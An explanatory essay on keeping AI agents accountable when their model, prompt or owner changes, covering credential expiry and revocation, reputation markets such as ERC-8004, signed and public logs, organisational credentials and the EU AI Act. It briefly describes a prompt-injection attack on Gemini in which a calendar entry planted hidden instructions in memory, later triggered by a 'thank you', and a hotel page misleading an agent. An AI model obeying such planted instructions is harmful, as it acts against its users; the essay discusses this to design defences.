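A certificate expires without anyone having to report a problem or check a revocation list. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of web certificates in stages. Twenty-five certificate issuers voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five issuers abstained.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
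| March 15, 2026 to March 14, 2027 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 to March 14, 2029 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argued that the facts in a certificate become less reliable over time, and that revocation lists and online status checks don't protect users adequately. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce its maximum certificate lifetime from 90 days to 45 by February 2028, and already offers six-day certificates, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The Forum doesn't require issuers to revoke certificates with lifetimes as short as six days.

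The ballot also limits how long an issuer can reuse an old check. Web issuers can currently renew a certificate using evidence that is months old. By 2029, an issuer will have to confirm that the applicant controls the domain no more than ten days before it issues a certificate. Without this limit, issuers could renew certificates every 47 days without rechecking who controls the domain. For agents, the equivalent would be a limit on the age of the last configuration check.

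### How many actions get through

Agents can act often enough to make small delays expensive. Suppose an agent takes $r$ actions a minute. Let $a$ be the number of minutes between the event that should lead to revocation and the revocation itself. After that, a relying party keeps accepting the agent until it learns of the revocation, which takes $d$ minutes, or until the credential expires, which takes $T$ minutes. The number of actions it accepts after the event is at most

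$$N = r\,(a + \min(d, T))$$

If an agent acts once a minute and the issuer revokes its 47-day credential with 44 days left, a relying party that never checks for revocation would accept up to $44 \times 24 \times 60 = 63{,}360$ further actions. The table compares this with other arrangements, counting only actions after the revocation.

| Time left on the credential | How the relying party checks | Further actions accepted, at most |
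|---|---|---|
| 44 days | Never | 63,360 |
| 44 days | Downloads an up-to-date list every 12 hours | 720 |
| 6 days | Never | 8,640 |
| 1 hour | Never | 60 |

The issuer can decline to renew a one-hour credential. If the agent overspends on 4 per cent of its bookings, it would overspend about 2,500 times in 63,360 bookings and two or three times in 60.

But the table leaves out $a$, which may be the largest part of the total after a swap. If nobody notices the problem for ten days, the agent takes 14,400 actions. Short-lived credentials don't prevent this, because an automatic system would renew a one-hour credential 240 times in that period.

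### A fresh identity for every task

Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a blog article, proposes that an agent receive a new credential for each task and lose it when the task ends. The process resembles automatic renewal of web certificates:

1. The agent collects attestation evidence about its software and surroundings, along with proof of what its user has authorised.
2. A server checks the evidence.
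3. A policy engine decides which identity and permissions the evidence justifies.
4. The server issues a credential for that user and task.

In the article's example, the credential lasts 30 minutes and allows the agent to sign documents and read a calendar. A thief would have little time to use it, and the agent couldn't accumulate permissions from one task to the next. On both counts, it is clearly better than a key that works for months.

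Its effect on swaps depends on what the server checks each time. The sample policy requires a particular user, model name and model provider. If the travel company used such a policy and it named M1, the agent would get no credential after the move to M2 until someone, probably at the travel company, changed the policy. The policy doesn't cover the prompt, so the agent could keep getting credentials with the line about direct flights in place. It would also get them if the supplier changed the weights but kept the model's name.

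The article proposes attaching these claims to attestation evidence by including their hash in a hardware-signed report. This prevents anyone from altering the claims later, but the article describes them, including the model's name, as assertions the agent cannot independently verify. The server would also need an independently measured digest of the configuration.

Replacing an agent's credential also fails to erase malicious instructions from its memory. The article's main example is an attack on Google's Gemini in which a calendar entry planted hidden instructions there, and an ordinary "thank you" triggered them days later. If the agent reloads the same memory for its next task, the server will give a new credential to an agent that is still compromised. The article calls for isolating sessions from one another, which would do more to stop this attack than a new credential would.

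Frequent renewal also makes the issuer a point of failure. Mark Novak, commenting on the article, warned that the service that checks attestation evidence would have to be fast and almost always available. A company with 1,000 copies of an agent, each starting a new task every minute, would need 1.44 million credentials a day. Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled far more requests, but it answered most of them with stored responses, which a server can't do if it must check each agent afresh. If the server failed for an hour, every agent with a 30-minute credential would have to stop.

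The travel company could compromise by using credentials that last one hour and requiring a new configuration check whenever the prompt or model changes, and at least once a day. An undeclared change could then go unnoticed for up to a day. For work more dangerous than booking flights, the issuer could check the configuration at every renewal.

### Past orders, copies and sub-agents

Suppose an agent orders an airline ticket on Friday, signing the order with key K, and the issuer revokes K on Saturday. The revocation doesn't cancel the ticket. The signature still verifies, and whether the airline should rely on it depends on why the issuer revoked K and when the order was signed. If K was stolen, an order dated before the theft may still be forged, because the thief could have backdated it. The airline therefore needs its own record of when the order arrived, or a signed timestamp from someone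 it trusts.

If the issuer revoked a configuration instead, Friday's order is still evidence against the travel company. The revocation is a good reason to review everything the agent has bought since Thursday, but it shouldn't release the company from those purchases. Otherwise, operators could escape bad deals by declaring their own agents defective.

The company could also disown the order by falsely claiming that K was stolen. It could revoke K on Saturday and say the theft happened on Thursday. Web issuers can backdate a revocation to when the theft began, which is useful if the claim is true. But as Zhang and colleagues noted, issuers don't necessarily verify the reason for a revocation. A court would need other evidence, such as the key store's log.

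Evidence of a revocation may also disappear. The Forum's rules let an issuer remove a revoked certificate from its list after the certificate expires, so a customer who sued a year later might not find the entry. A one-hour credential may never have had an entry, because the issuer only had to stop renewing it. Issuers of short-lived credentials should record each refusal to renew, the reason for it, and the last configuration they checked.

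After revocation, an agent can keep running and can still use any service that doesn't check its credential or that accepts an API key instead. If a thousand copies share K, revoking K affects all of them. This is appropriate if M2 is at fault, since they all run it, but excessive if a malicious hotel page misled only one. Giving each copy its own credential would let the issuer revoke only the misled copy's credential.

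Sub-agents raise a similar problem. Suppose the travel agent gives a hotel-booking agent a token that lasts until midnight, and the issuer revokes the travel agent's credential at noon. If the hotel checks only that token, it will accept bookings for another 12 hours. To prevent this, the hotel has to check every credential in the chain, or the travel agent has to issue tokens that expire no later than its own credential.

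The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment leaves most of this untested. Nguyen and Husain simulated revoking a whole partner organisation but not a single agent. When they added the layer that refused revoked partners, the share of these attacks stopped rose from 37 to 93 per cent, and four of the five remaining failures were trials in which no judge returned a verdict. Each organisation in their design keeps its own revocation list, and they did not build a way to share updates. When a request arrived from another organisation, the only check on entry was whether the receiving organisation had revoked that partner. An airline that could revoke only whole partners would have to either accept the faulty booking agent or refuse every agent the travel company runs.

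## Reputation that outlasts a change of model or owner

An airline that can't inspect an agent's configuration may look at its record instead. Suppose the travel company's agent has signed 1,000 bookings with K and exceeded the customer's limit on two of them. The airline might conclude that the agent overspends on about 0.2 per cent of bookings and accept the next order. Reputation in this sense is a forecast drawn from a record, and it rests on the rarely stated assumption that whatever produced the record will also produce the next act.

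A swap can make this premise false while K stays valid. Suppose M1 made the first 950 bookings without a mistake, and M2 made the last 50, including both overspends. M2's own rate is 4 per cent, twenty times the airline's figure, although 50 bookings are too few to measure it well. If M1 had made 9,950 bookings without a mistake before the swap, the overall rate would have been 0.02 per cent, and the change would have been even harder to notice.

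Part of an agent's record is about its operator. If the travel company has promptly refunded every overspend, it will probably refund the next one too, whichever model caused it. If the company sold the agent, the new owner might keep the same model and prompt, so that the agent overspent no more than before, but refuse all refunds. A single score attached to K combines the forecast of overspending with the forecast of refunds, so nobody can tell which one a change has made unreliable.

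### Cheap identities and valuable ones

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described how a cheat can drop a bad record and come back as a newcomer if new names are free. Everyone else then has reason to distrust newcomers, and honest ones are treated poorly until they prove themselves. An entry fee would discourage cheats but might keep out people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick also considered having a trusted intermediary issue each person only one free identifier. A bare key is about as easy to replace as an identity can be, since an operator can generate a new one in well under a second.

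Making identities last solves that problem, but it also lets a holder profit by using up a good record, because the record brings in business. An operator could earn high ratings with an expensive model, then switch to a cheaper one and keep the savings until its ratings fall. It could also steal from its customers or sell the identity to someone who will.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, worked out when a better reputation makes theft more tempting. In their model, an agent handles an amount of business $v$ that grows with its reputation. It can earn a fee $f$ on each unit, or steal a share $\theta$ of what it is handling and start again with almost no reputation. A discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much next period's income is worth today. An honest agent's future fees are then worth

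$$fv(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots) = \frac{fv}{1-\beta}$$

so extra business adds to the temptation if

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}$$

The left side is what a thief gains from each extra unit of business, and the right side is what an honest agent gains from it over time. Gatta and colleagues mostly use a fee of 0.06 and a stealable share of 0.7. With $\beta = 0.9$, the right side is 0.6, which is below 0.7, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. Raising $\beta$ to 0.95 makes the right side 1.2, so a better reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest.

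The inequality shows only which way the temptation moves. Whether theft pays also depends on the cost of starting again. Suppose that cost is 15,000 euros, each period is a month, and the new identity earns too little to matter:

| Customers' money handled each month | Steal once and restart | Stay honest, β = 0.9 | Stay honest, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 euros | 55,000 euros | 60,000 euros | 120,000 euros |
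| 200,000 euros | 125,000 euros | 120,000 euros | 240,000 euros |

In both rows, the more patient operator does better by staying honest, but the less patient one does better by stealing once the business doubles.

This simple version assumes that reputation changes very slowly and that theft resets it to the lowest level. Theft would be worthwhile more often than the table suggests if a thief could rebuild a reputation within weeks or keep part of the old record. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, theft was generally worthwhile in fewer situations if the agent had to start afresh than if it kept the same identity with a damaged score. A persistent identity therefore deters misconduct only if the misconduct damages the record for a long time.

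The model also assumes that one party controls the agent throughout. If the identity can be sold, a reputation valuable enough to keep its first owner honest may not prevent theft by the next. In the first row, an operator with $\beta = 0.9$ would rather stay honest than steal. But a buyer who plans to steal 70,000 euros and never return could offer 65,000 for the identity, which is more than honest work is worth to the seller. The seller could accept without knowing what the buyer intends.

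### Extensions, apps and domains

For years, buyers of software have exploited the trust that users placed in it under previous owners. The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by pausing unused tabs, had about two million users when its developer sold it in 2020. The new owner acquired its name, reviews and existing installations, and Chrome installed the new owner's updates automatically. Google removed the extension as malware in February 2021.

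Android relies on keys more directly. A phone accepts an app update if it is signed with the same key as the installed version, or with a newer key authorized by a signature from the old one. This stops people without the key from replacing the app, but a buyer who gets the key can still do so. In December 2020, an update turned Barcode Scanner, an app with more than ten million installations, into malware that opened advertisements in the browser. LavaBird, the listed publisher, said it had been selling the app and had let the buyer publish an update to check that the signing key worked.

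A domain name can change hands without a sale. When an owner lets a name expire, anyone can register it and receive the visitors, email and automatic connections meant for the previous owner. *Domain-Z* (Lever et al., 2016) calls this "residual trust". Over six years, the study identified two groups of expired domains that had been re-registered for malicious purposes: 27,758 from public blacklists and 238,279 contacted by malware. If the travel company went bankrupt and its domain lapsed, a new registrant could publish an Agent Card at the old address and obtain a valid web certificate for it.

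### ERC-8004 and its identities for sale

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on compatible networks. It defines separate registries for identities, client feedback, and independent checks of an agent's work. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) gave each agent a numbered entry controlled by a blockchain address, and mentioned transferable tokens only as a possible future direction. A later draft published by Ethereum made each identity a non-fungible token (NFT), the kind of digital property that people trade as collectibles. The owner can transfer the token and replace the file that describes the agent.

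When a token changes hands, the registry clears the agent's payment address but keeps its feedback. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, warns that the current operator may therefore have bought the agent's clean reputation. Singh adds that when the model changes, "last month's feedback describes last month's agent". The description file is not required to name the model, and a commenter in the forum thread *ERC-8004* noted that the standard offers no way to verify that a running agent matches its description. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and its past behaviour.

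In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three networks up to May 13, 2026. Most did not lead to anything usable, and on Ethereum 53 per cent had no description file.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
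| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged for sharing a source of funds | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

One feedback record was enough to fabricate a good reputation for the typical agent. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, the number of perfect scores it needs to reach an average of $\tau$ out of 100 is

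$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(\tau - m)}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

An agent with four ratings averaging 88 needs only one rating of 100 to raise its average above 90. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can rate from a second wallet. Destroying a reputation is just as easy because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

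These attacks work against a plain, unfiltered average, which the standard's documentation warns against using. A careful airline could count only reviews that come with proof of payment, but at most 0.6 per cent of records on any network included such proof, which the registry doesn't check. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the records that claimed to include proof came from flagged reviewers. A shared source of funds doesn't prove collusion, because one platform may fund many unrelated wallets. The true share of fake reviews could therefore be lower. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received only 70 cents, so the study is better evidence that the ratings are easy to fake than that anyone has lost much money by trusting them.

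Xiong and colleagues collected transfers of ownership but reported no sales or prices, so their data don't show how often people sell reputations. Many of the transfers were probably not sales. One account linked to the platform Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. The researchers' six recommendations deal with empty registrations and unreliable feedback. Even if developers adopted all six and every review were genuine, reviews could still describe a previous owner or a retired model.

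The third registry could help, because independent validators could use it to publish hardware attestations or repeat an agent's work. No one had deployed it on the main networks during the study, and the blockchain infrastructure company Quicknode (2026) listed it as pending in April. According to Singh, its developers had withdrawn it for rework by September, and it was not part of the official release. Agents were still being registered without it, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain markets by October.

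Related standards would make agents easier to trade. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes ERC-7857, in which an agent's token can carry encrypted data such as the model's weights. A buyer who kept using those weights would preserve at least part of what earned the agent its record. *ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026) proposes letting an outside token control an ERC-8004 identity. Someone could then take over an agent by buying that token, and an airline that watched only for transfers of the identity itself might miss the change.

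### What to do with the old record

A relying party could discard an agent's record whenever its owner or configuration changes, but this would mainly hurt small operators. As with the auditor's test bookings, $n$ bookings without overspending show only that the overspending rate is probably below about $3/n$. A company that makes 100 bookings a month and upgrades its model every month could never demonstrate a rate below 3 per cent. A company with 100,000 bookings a month could demonstrate a rate below 0.3 per cent within a day of each upgrade. The small company might postpone upgrades, including security fixes, or stop reporting them. An operator with a terrible record could also erase it by changing a comma in its prompt. To prevent this, complaints would have to stay with the operator even when praise for the old configuration lapsed.

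Resetting the record after a change of owner is easier to justify. Honest changes of owner are rarer than changes of model, and platforms that hand out new identities usually do so before there is any record to lose. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent registries, requires the old controller to authorise a transfer and the new one to confirm it, and keeps both statements on file. A relying party could then count only what happened after the transfer. Banning transfers would be worse, because a seller could hand over the private key in secret, or sell the whole company, and leave no public trace.

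With separate records for each configuration, nobody has to throw anything away. The airline would see 950 bookings by M1 and 50 by M2, provided every order carried a digest it could trust. Its difficulty would be that each new record starts out thin, so it would be tempted to borrow from the old one. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study the same difficulty with separate ratings for each of an agent's skills. Applied to models, their method would estimate M2's success rate as

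$$\hat{s}_2 = \frac{n_2 s_2 + w\,n_1 s_1}{n_2 + w\,n_1}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of bookings, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares that stayed within the limit, and $w$ is the weight given to the old model's record. Even with $w = 0.1$, M2's apparent overspending rate falls from 4 per cent to 1.4.

Borrowing also invites abuse. In one of Xia and Wang's experiments, an agent with a perfect record at an easy skill and no record at the skill that mattered took over work that had been going to the best available agent. It was worse than that agent by 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator might similarly build a record with an excellent model and then let an untested one inherit it. Requiring an agent to have some direct evidence of its own before borrowing limited the attack but did not end it. That rule would also give honest operators a slow start after every upgrade.

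Another option is to let old ratings fade, which works even if nobody reports a change. Suppose each new booking reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1 per cent. After M2's first ten bookings, M1's would still have 90 per cent of the weight, and that share would fall to half only after 69. The weights would also never add up to more than 100 bookings, so even an operator that changed nothing for years could not demonstrate a rate much below 3 per cent. Faster fading would reveal a swap sooner but leave everyone with less evidence of their past performance. Complaints would fade too, which would help a thief who is willing to wait.

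A relying party can also limit what it stands to lose. In AgentValve, participants extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the recipient. Creating 10,000 fake identities that praise one another does not increase the total that honest participants have put at risk. Someone who bought a trusted identity could still steal, but only up to that total. An honest operator can upgrade without penalty, but a newcomer has to earn or buy some trust before taking large orders.

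Gatta and colleagues consider a bond, which an operator deposits and loses if it steals. Suppose the bond is 20 per cent of the money handled, and tying it up costs the operator 3 per cent of its value each month. For the impatient operator with 200,000 euros of business, theft now yields 85,000 euros and honesty 108,000, so honesty becomes the better choice. The bond also discourages a secret sale to a thief, who would gain only 50,000 euros from the smaller business after losing the bond, less than the 54,000 that honest work is worth to the seller.

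The operator can keep the same bond through any number of upgrades, which makes it the best of these remedies for a company that changes models every month. But in this example the bond takes a tenth of the operator's fees, and in Gatta and colleagues' model a larger bond can lead honest agents to put less effort into quality. Someone also has to decide when an operator forfeits it. Theft is a clear case, but Friday's 1,150-euro ticket may have been an honest mistake by a new model. If operators lost the bond for every overspend, each upgrade would put it at risk, but if they lost it only for deliberate fraud, the customer would get nothing from it after an honest mistake.

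## Establishing who is responsible after a change

The customer complains to an ombudsman, who assigns an investigator to Friday's ticket. At first the investigator has only the signed order, the certificate for K and the customer's copy of the message that set the 800-euro limit.

The signature verifies and the certificate names the travel company, so the investigator knows whom to contact. The message shows that the order broke the limit, which may be enough to get the customer a refund. But of the five questions she needs to ask, the signature helps answer only who controlled the key, and it cannot rule out that someone stole it. If an employee says the agent had not changed for weeks, she has nothing in her file to contradict them.

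### The same purchase with a signed log

Now suppose the company keeps a signed log with an entry for every order. Each entry contains the time, a hash of the order, and the configuration digest with its component hashes. Suppose also that she has good reason to trust the digests, for example because protected hardware produced them.

She hashes the airline's copy of the order and finds the matching entry, which has the digest 1f48. Monday's entries have 70de. The hashes for the weights and the prompt both differ from Monday's, and the new values first appear at 14:10 on Thursday, so the company can no longer say that nothing changed. She asks for the prompt and its salt, hashes them together and gets e904, the value in Friday's entry. She can now read the added line about direct flights.

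The line looks suspicious, but so does the new model. To separate them, she needs to run both models with both prompts on Friday's inputs, many times each. Here are some invented results, showing how often the agent exceeded the limit in 200 runs:

| | Old prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 6 |
| M2 | 2 | 58 |

Either change alone would have done little harm, but together they produced an overspend in 29 per cent of runs. Let $q_1$ be the rate with a change and $q_0$ the rate without it. If the change never prevents an overspend that would otherwise have happened, the probability that Friday's overspend depended on it is

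$$\frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1}$$

This is (29 − 1)/29, or about 97 per cent, for the prompt edit with M2 in place, and (29 − 3)/29, or about 90 per cent, for the change of model with the edited prompt in place. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the same overspend can depend on both changes. She can't work out from the results how to divide the blame, because that depends on what each party had promised and on whether the company should have tested the combination before using it.

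The log contains none of the material for this experiment. She can use a digest to check a prompt or model file that somebody gives her, but she cannot recover either from it. She also needs the exact text that the model received on Friday, including the fare results and any web pages, which may have changed since. Storing this text is cheap, since an agent that makes 1,000 bookings a day, with ten model calls per booking and 40 kilobytes of text per call, produces 400 megabytes a day. The weights are harder to keep, because a company that rents M1 depends on the supplier to keep a working copy after retiring it.

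| Question | Signed order and certificate | What the log adds | What she still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the key? | Probably the company | Whether the company's own system recorded the order | Records of access to the key store |
| Who authorised the act? | The company's name | Nothing, unless entries also refer to the customer's instructions | The customer's message or signed limit |
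| What configuration was running? | Nothing | The digest, and when it changed | The prompt and the model behind the hashes |
| Why did it act so? | Nothing | Which parts to test | Both models, both prompts and Friday's inputs |
| Who can stop it or make it good? | Whom to ask for a refund | Which earlier configuration to restore | The supplier's help, if M2 is at fault |

### Hash chains and their weak points

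Signing each entry separately would not stop the company from removing an awkward one. Designers therefore chain the entries together. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, the log's software computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

and signs $h_i$. Each value depends on every earlier entry. If somebody changes Thursday's first entry or removes it, the hashes after it no longer match.

ATI, the system that Nguyen and Husain built to check agents across organisations, has a log of this kind. Each entry records the agent, the model, the time, the tool, and a hash of what the agent sent to the tool. Entries don't yet include a hash of the prompt, so our investigator would have learned about M2 but not about the line on direct flights. In a short test, the verification program caught changes to any of the recorded fields, as well as forged signatures.

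It did not catch deletions from the end, because nothing in the log records how many entries there should be. If Friday's order is entry 1,000 and the company deletes it, the remaining 999 entries still form a valid chain. Whoever holds the signing key can also rewrite the log. The company could replace M2 with M1 in every entry since Thursday, recompute the hashes and sign them all again.

Nguyen and Husain suggest recording the log's state outside the organisation, adding independent witnesses, or protecting the signing key with hardware. The hardware would protect the key from theft, but the company could still use it to sign a false history unless the hardware also prevented it from signing a second version of entry 1,000. Outside copies are more useful against a dishonest operator. If the company had sent the airline the latest $h_i$ with every order, the airline could show that any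 log without Friday's value was incomplete or altered.

### Certificate Transparency

Web certificates had a similar problem, since an issuer's own records were little help if the issuer was careless or an intruder controlled them. In 2013 Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper published the design of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that nobody can edit without being detected.

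Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which hashes are combined in pairs until only one, the root, remains. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the hashes of four certificates, the root is

$$R = H(H(a,b),\,H(c,d))$$

To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the log's server supplies $d$ and $H(a,b)$. The person checking computes $H(c,d)$, combines it with $H(a,b)$ and compares the result with $R$. The proof grows so slowly that a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte.

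The server signs each new root and can give a short proof that the new tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Anyone who saved last week's root can therefore detect a deletion, even from the end of the log. A dishonest server might still show different trees to different people, so readers need to compare the roots they received.

In practice, the system works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer submits it to several logs.
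2. Each log returns a signed promise to include it, typically within 24 hours.
3. The issuer delivers the certificate to the website along with these promises.
4. The visitor's browser rejects the certificate if it has too few promises from logs the browser accepts.
5. Monitors, run by companies and volunteers, read the logs and alert domain owners to new certificates in their names.

The logs make it much harder to use a false certificate in secret, though they do not stop an issuer from making one. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec's Thawte brand had issued it during a test, and Google announced the discovery within four days. Further searches found thousands of improper test certificates, most for domains that nobody had registered. In 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer used the logs to find more, and browser makers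 eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Chrome has required logging for all new public certificates since the end of April 2018. Apple followed that year, and Firefox did in 2025.

The logs are useful only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian issuer, Fina, created twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service. The certificates appeared in the public logs, and Cloudflare offers customers a monitoring service, but it did not learn of them until September 2025.

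### A public log of configuration digests

The travel company could publish its digests in a similar log. The company could then not delete Friday's entry or change M2 to M1 without leaving evidence. Airlines could refuse any order that lacked a promise of inclusion, just as browsers refuse certificates that lack one.

But the log would not ensure that the digests were accurate. Google recognised the Thawte certificate as improper because it knew which certificates it had requested. Outsiders have no such knowledge of what the travel company runs. A monitor could still alert airlines when an agent switched to a digest that no auditor had tested, or to weights that the supplier had withdrawn. The company could also watch for entries it had not made, which might be its first sign of an intruder.

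Publishing every order would also let competitors count the company's bookings. If the supplier publishes the hash of M2, competitors could see which model the company uses and when it adopted it. If the company returned to M1 after two days, they could guess that M2 had failed. Certificate logs have had milder problems of this kind, such as exposing the names of companies' internal servers.

The risk to customers is greater when each has a personal agent. A prompt written for one person produces a digest that probably nobody else has, so every service that sees it can recognise that customer. Flanagan worries about identifiers that let services link a person's activities in this way, because instructions to an agent can reveal much more than a browsing history. Flanagan gives the example of someone who wants a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without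 their employer finding out.

The company could limit the exposure by building its own Merkle tree each day and publishing only the root, which would not reveal the number of orders. Each airline would receive a proof for each of its orders. With 100,000 orders a day, a proof would contain 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. If each entry contained a salted hash of the digest, the company could keep the digest secret until a dispute and then reveal it to the investigator.

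However, the private version prevents most of the monitoring. A root published on Friday is good evidence of what the company had recorded by then, but nobody can spot an untested model by looking at it. A log can reveal the digest to selected parties, such as an auditor or a regulator, but everyone else must then trust them to watch. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) describes a similar plan for zERC20, a private payment system. On a valid legal request, its operator will be able to give investigators a key that opens one account's history while keeping the others confidential.

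For an ordinary travel company, the daily root seems the better choice. It costs almost nothing and prevents the company from rewriting its records after a complaint. Full publication would be easier to justify for an agent used by a government department, because the public has a stronger claim to know about a change.

### Credentials for organisations

The investigator must also be able to find the company. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes, called LEIs, for companies and other legal entities. Regulators introduced the codes after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had trouble working out which firms were exposed to which. A verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a credential that lets its holder cryptographically prove its link to an LEI. *AGTP-LEI* (2026), a draft specification for agents, describes GLEIF as the root of trust,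 with accredited issuers below it.

GLEIF proposes extending the chain to agents with an Agent Mandate Credential. For the travel company, it would run as follows:

1. GLEIF accredits an issuer.
2. The issuer gives the travel company a vLEI.
3. The company's finance director holds a credential for that role.
4. The director signs a mandate for the agent, stating what it may do, its spending limits, whom it may deal with and for how long.

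The airline could follow this chain from the order to a named official. An LEI also avoids the confusion over "Stripe, Inc", because the Kentucky and Delaware companies would have different codes, though someone would still have to check them. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, compares the LEI with a hardware key, which can show that an agent runs on a certain device but not that it represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam.

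Few businesses could use this yet. *The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) reports that there are just over three million LEIs, while one commercial database tracks more than 625 million businesses. Most holders are organisations that regulators require to have one. Holders have to renew their data only once a year, so it may be out of date after a company moves or is sold.

After Thursday's swap, every credential in the chain would still be true. The credentials would help find someone accountable, and the mandate would identify the person who gave the agent its authority, but none of them would contain information about M2. GLEIF recognises the problem and suggests keeping the agent's identifier stable and recording changes in a separate set of attributes. A mandate could then be limited to a stated configuration and period.

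GLEIF describes three ways to record the attributes. Each change could produce a new credential linked to the earlier ones, which is flexible but takes longer to check as the chain grows. The issuer could define all permitted variants in advance, but nobody can foresee every new model. Or the credential could contain the hash of an outside log, which keeps the credential small but makes it depend on whoever runs the log. GLEIF would prefer the organisation that uses an agent to issue these attributes itself, because the chain then leads back to a known legal entity. The investigator would then be relying on the travel company to vouch for its own configuration. GLEIF lists as an open problem how to prove that an agent is running the authorised configuration when it acts.

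### Three sources of a change

In the investigation above, the company had changed the model and the prompt on purpose. The evidence is different when the supplier or an intruder makes the change.

If the operator edits the prompt, the log shows a new prompt hash, and the company should have a record of who approved the edit. The supplier has a good defence, since M2 received different instructions. The company is responsible for the edit and for letting it go live without a test. Even if an employee made the mistake, the customer's complaint is against the company.

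If the supplier silently updates a rented model, the company's digest stays the same, so the investigator may wrongly conclude from the log that nothing changed. She would need signed receipts from the supplier or the supplier's own records. Without them, the company could rerun Friday's request, but only on whatever model the supplier runs today. The company would probably have to compensate the customer first and then try to recover the money from the supplier. Its success could depend on whether the contract promised a fixed version or notice of updates.

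An intruder who edits the prompt inside the company's systems leaves a new digest with no matching approval. Access records may show how the intruder got in. Even if the company is not to blame for the edit, it might still be at fault for weak security. An intruder at the supplier could alter M2 itself, and the company would see no more than it would after a silent update.

A thief might instead copy K and place orders from another computer. These orders would verify, but the company's log would have no entries for them. The missing entries would support the company's claim of theft, but entries would also be missing if the company had left out orders it regretted. If airlines accepted only orders with a promise of inclusion from an independent log, neither a thief with K alone nor a dishonest company could place an unlogged order.

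### Changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk AI system on its provider, usually the organisation that developed it and put it on the market. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. The high-risk list covers specified uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. Booking flights isn't on the list, so these rules don't apply to Friday's order. Once the rules take effect, they will apply to the employer that replaced the model behind its screening agent in May.

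The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the modified system then needs a new assessment. The paper lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that could matter, so an operator can't assume that only new weights count.

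Schnurr considers a retailer that buys a tool to rank outside job applicants. If the retailer adds video analysis and uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, the change is probably substantial. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, whether the change is substantial depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated. A provider therefore has some influence over the result, since a broad initial assessment leaves room for more changes later.

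Small changes can fall outside the definition. Schnurr suggests that regulators might periodically check whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial one, which would catch a company whose monthly edits each raise the error rate slightly. Interactions between systems are harder to deal with. In another of Schnurr's examples, a routine update makes a hospital's risk-scoring system more accurate, but two other systems that depend on its scores may now work less well, although nobody has modified them.

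A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the changed system. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider loses that status but must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. This could supply some of the evidence an investigator lacks, although the Act also protects trade secrets. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

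If the employer had bought its screening agent from a vendor and then changed the model, it might have become the provider without telling the vendor. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to notify the original provider.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that help people identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Article 12 does not mention configuration digests or hash chains. Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. If an applicant rejected in June complains the following January, the records might be gone.

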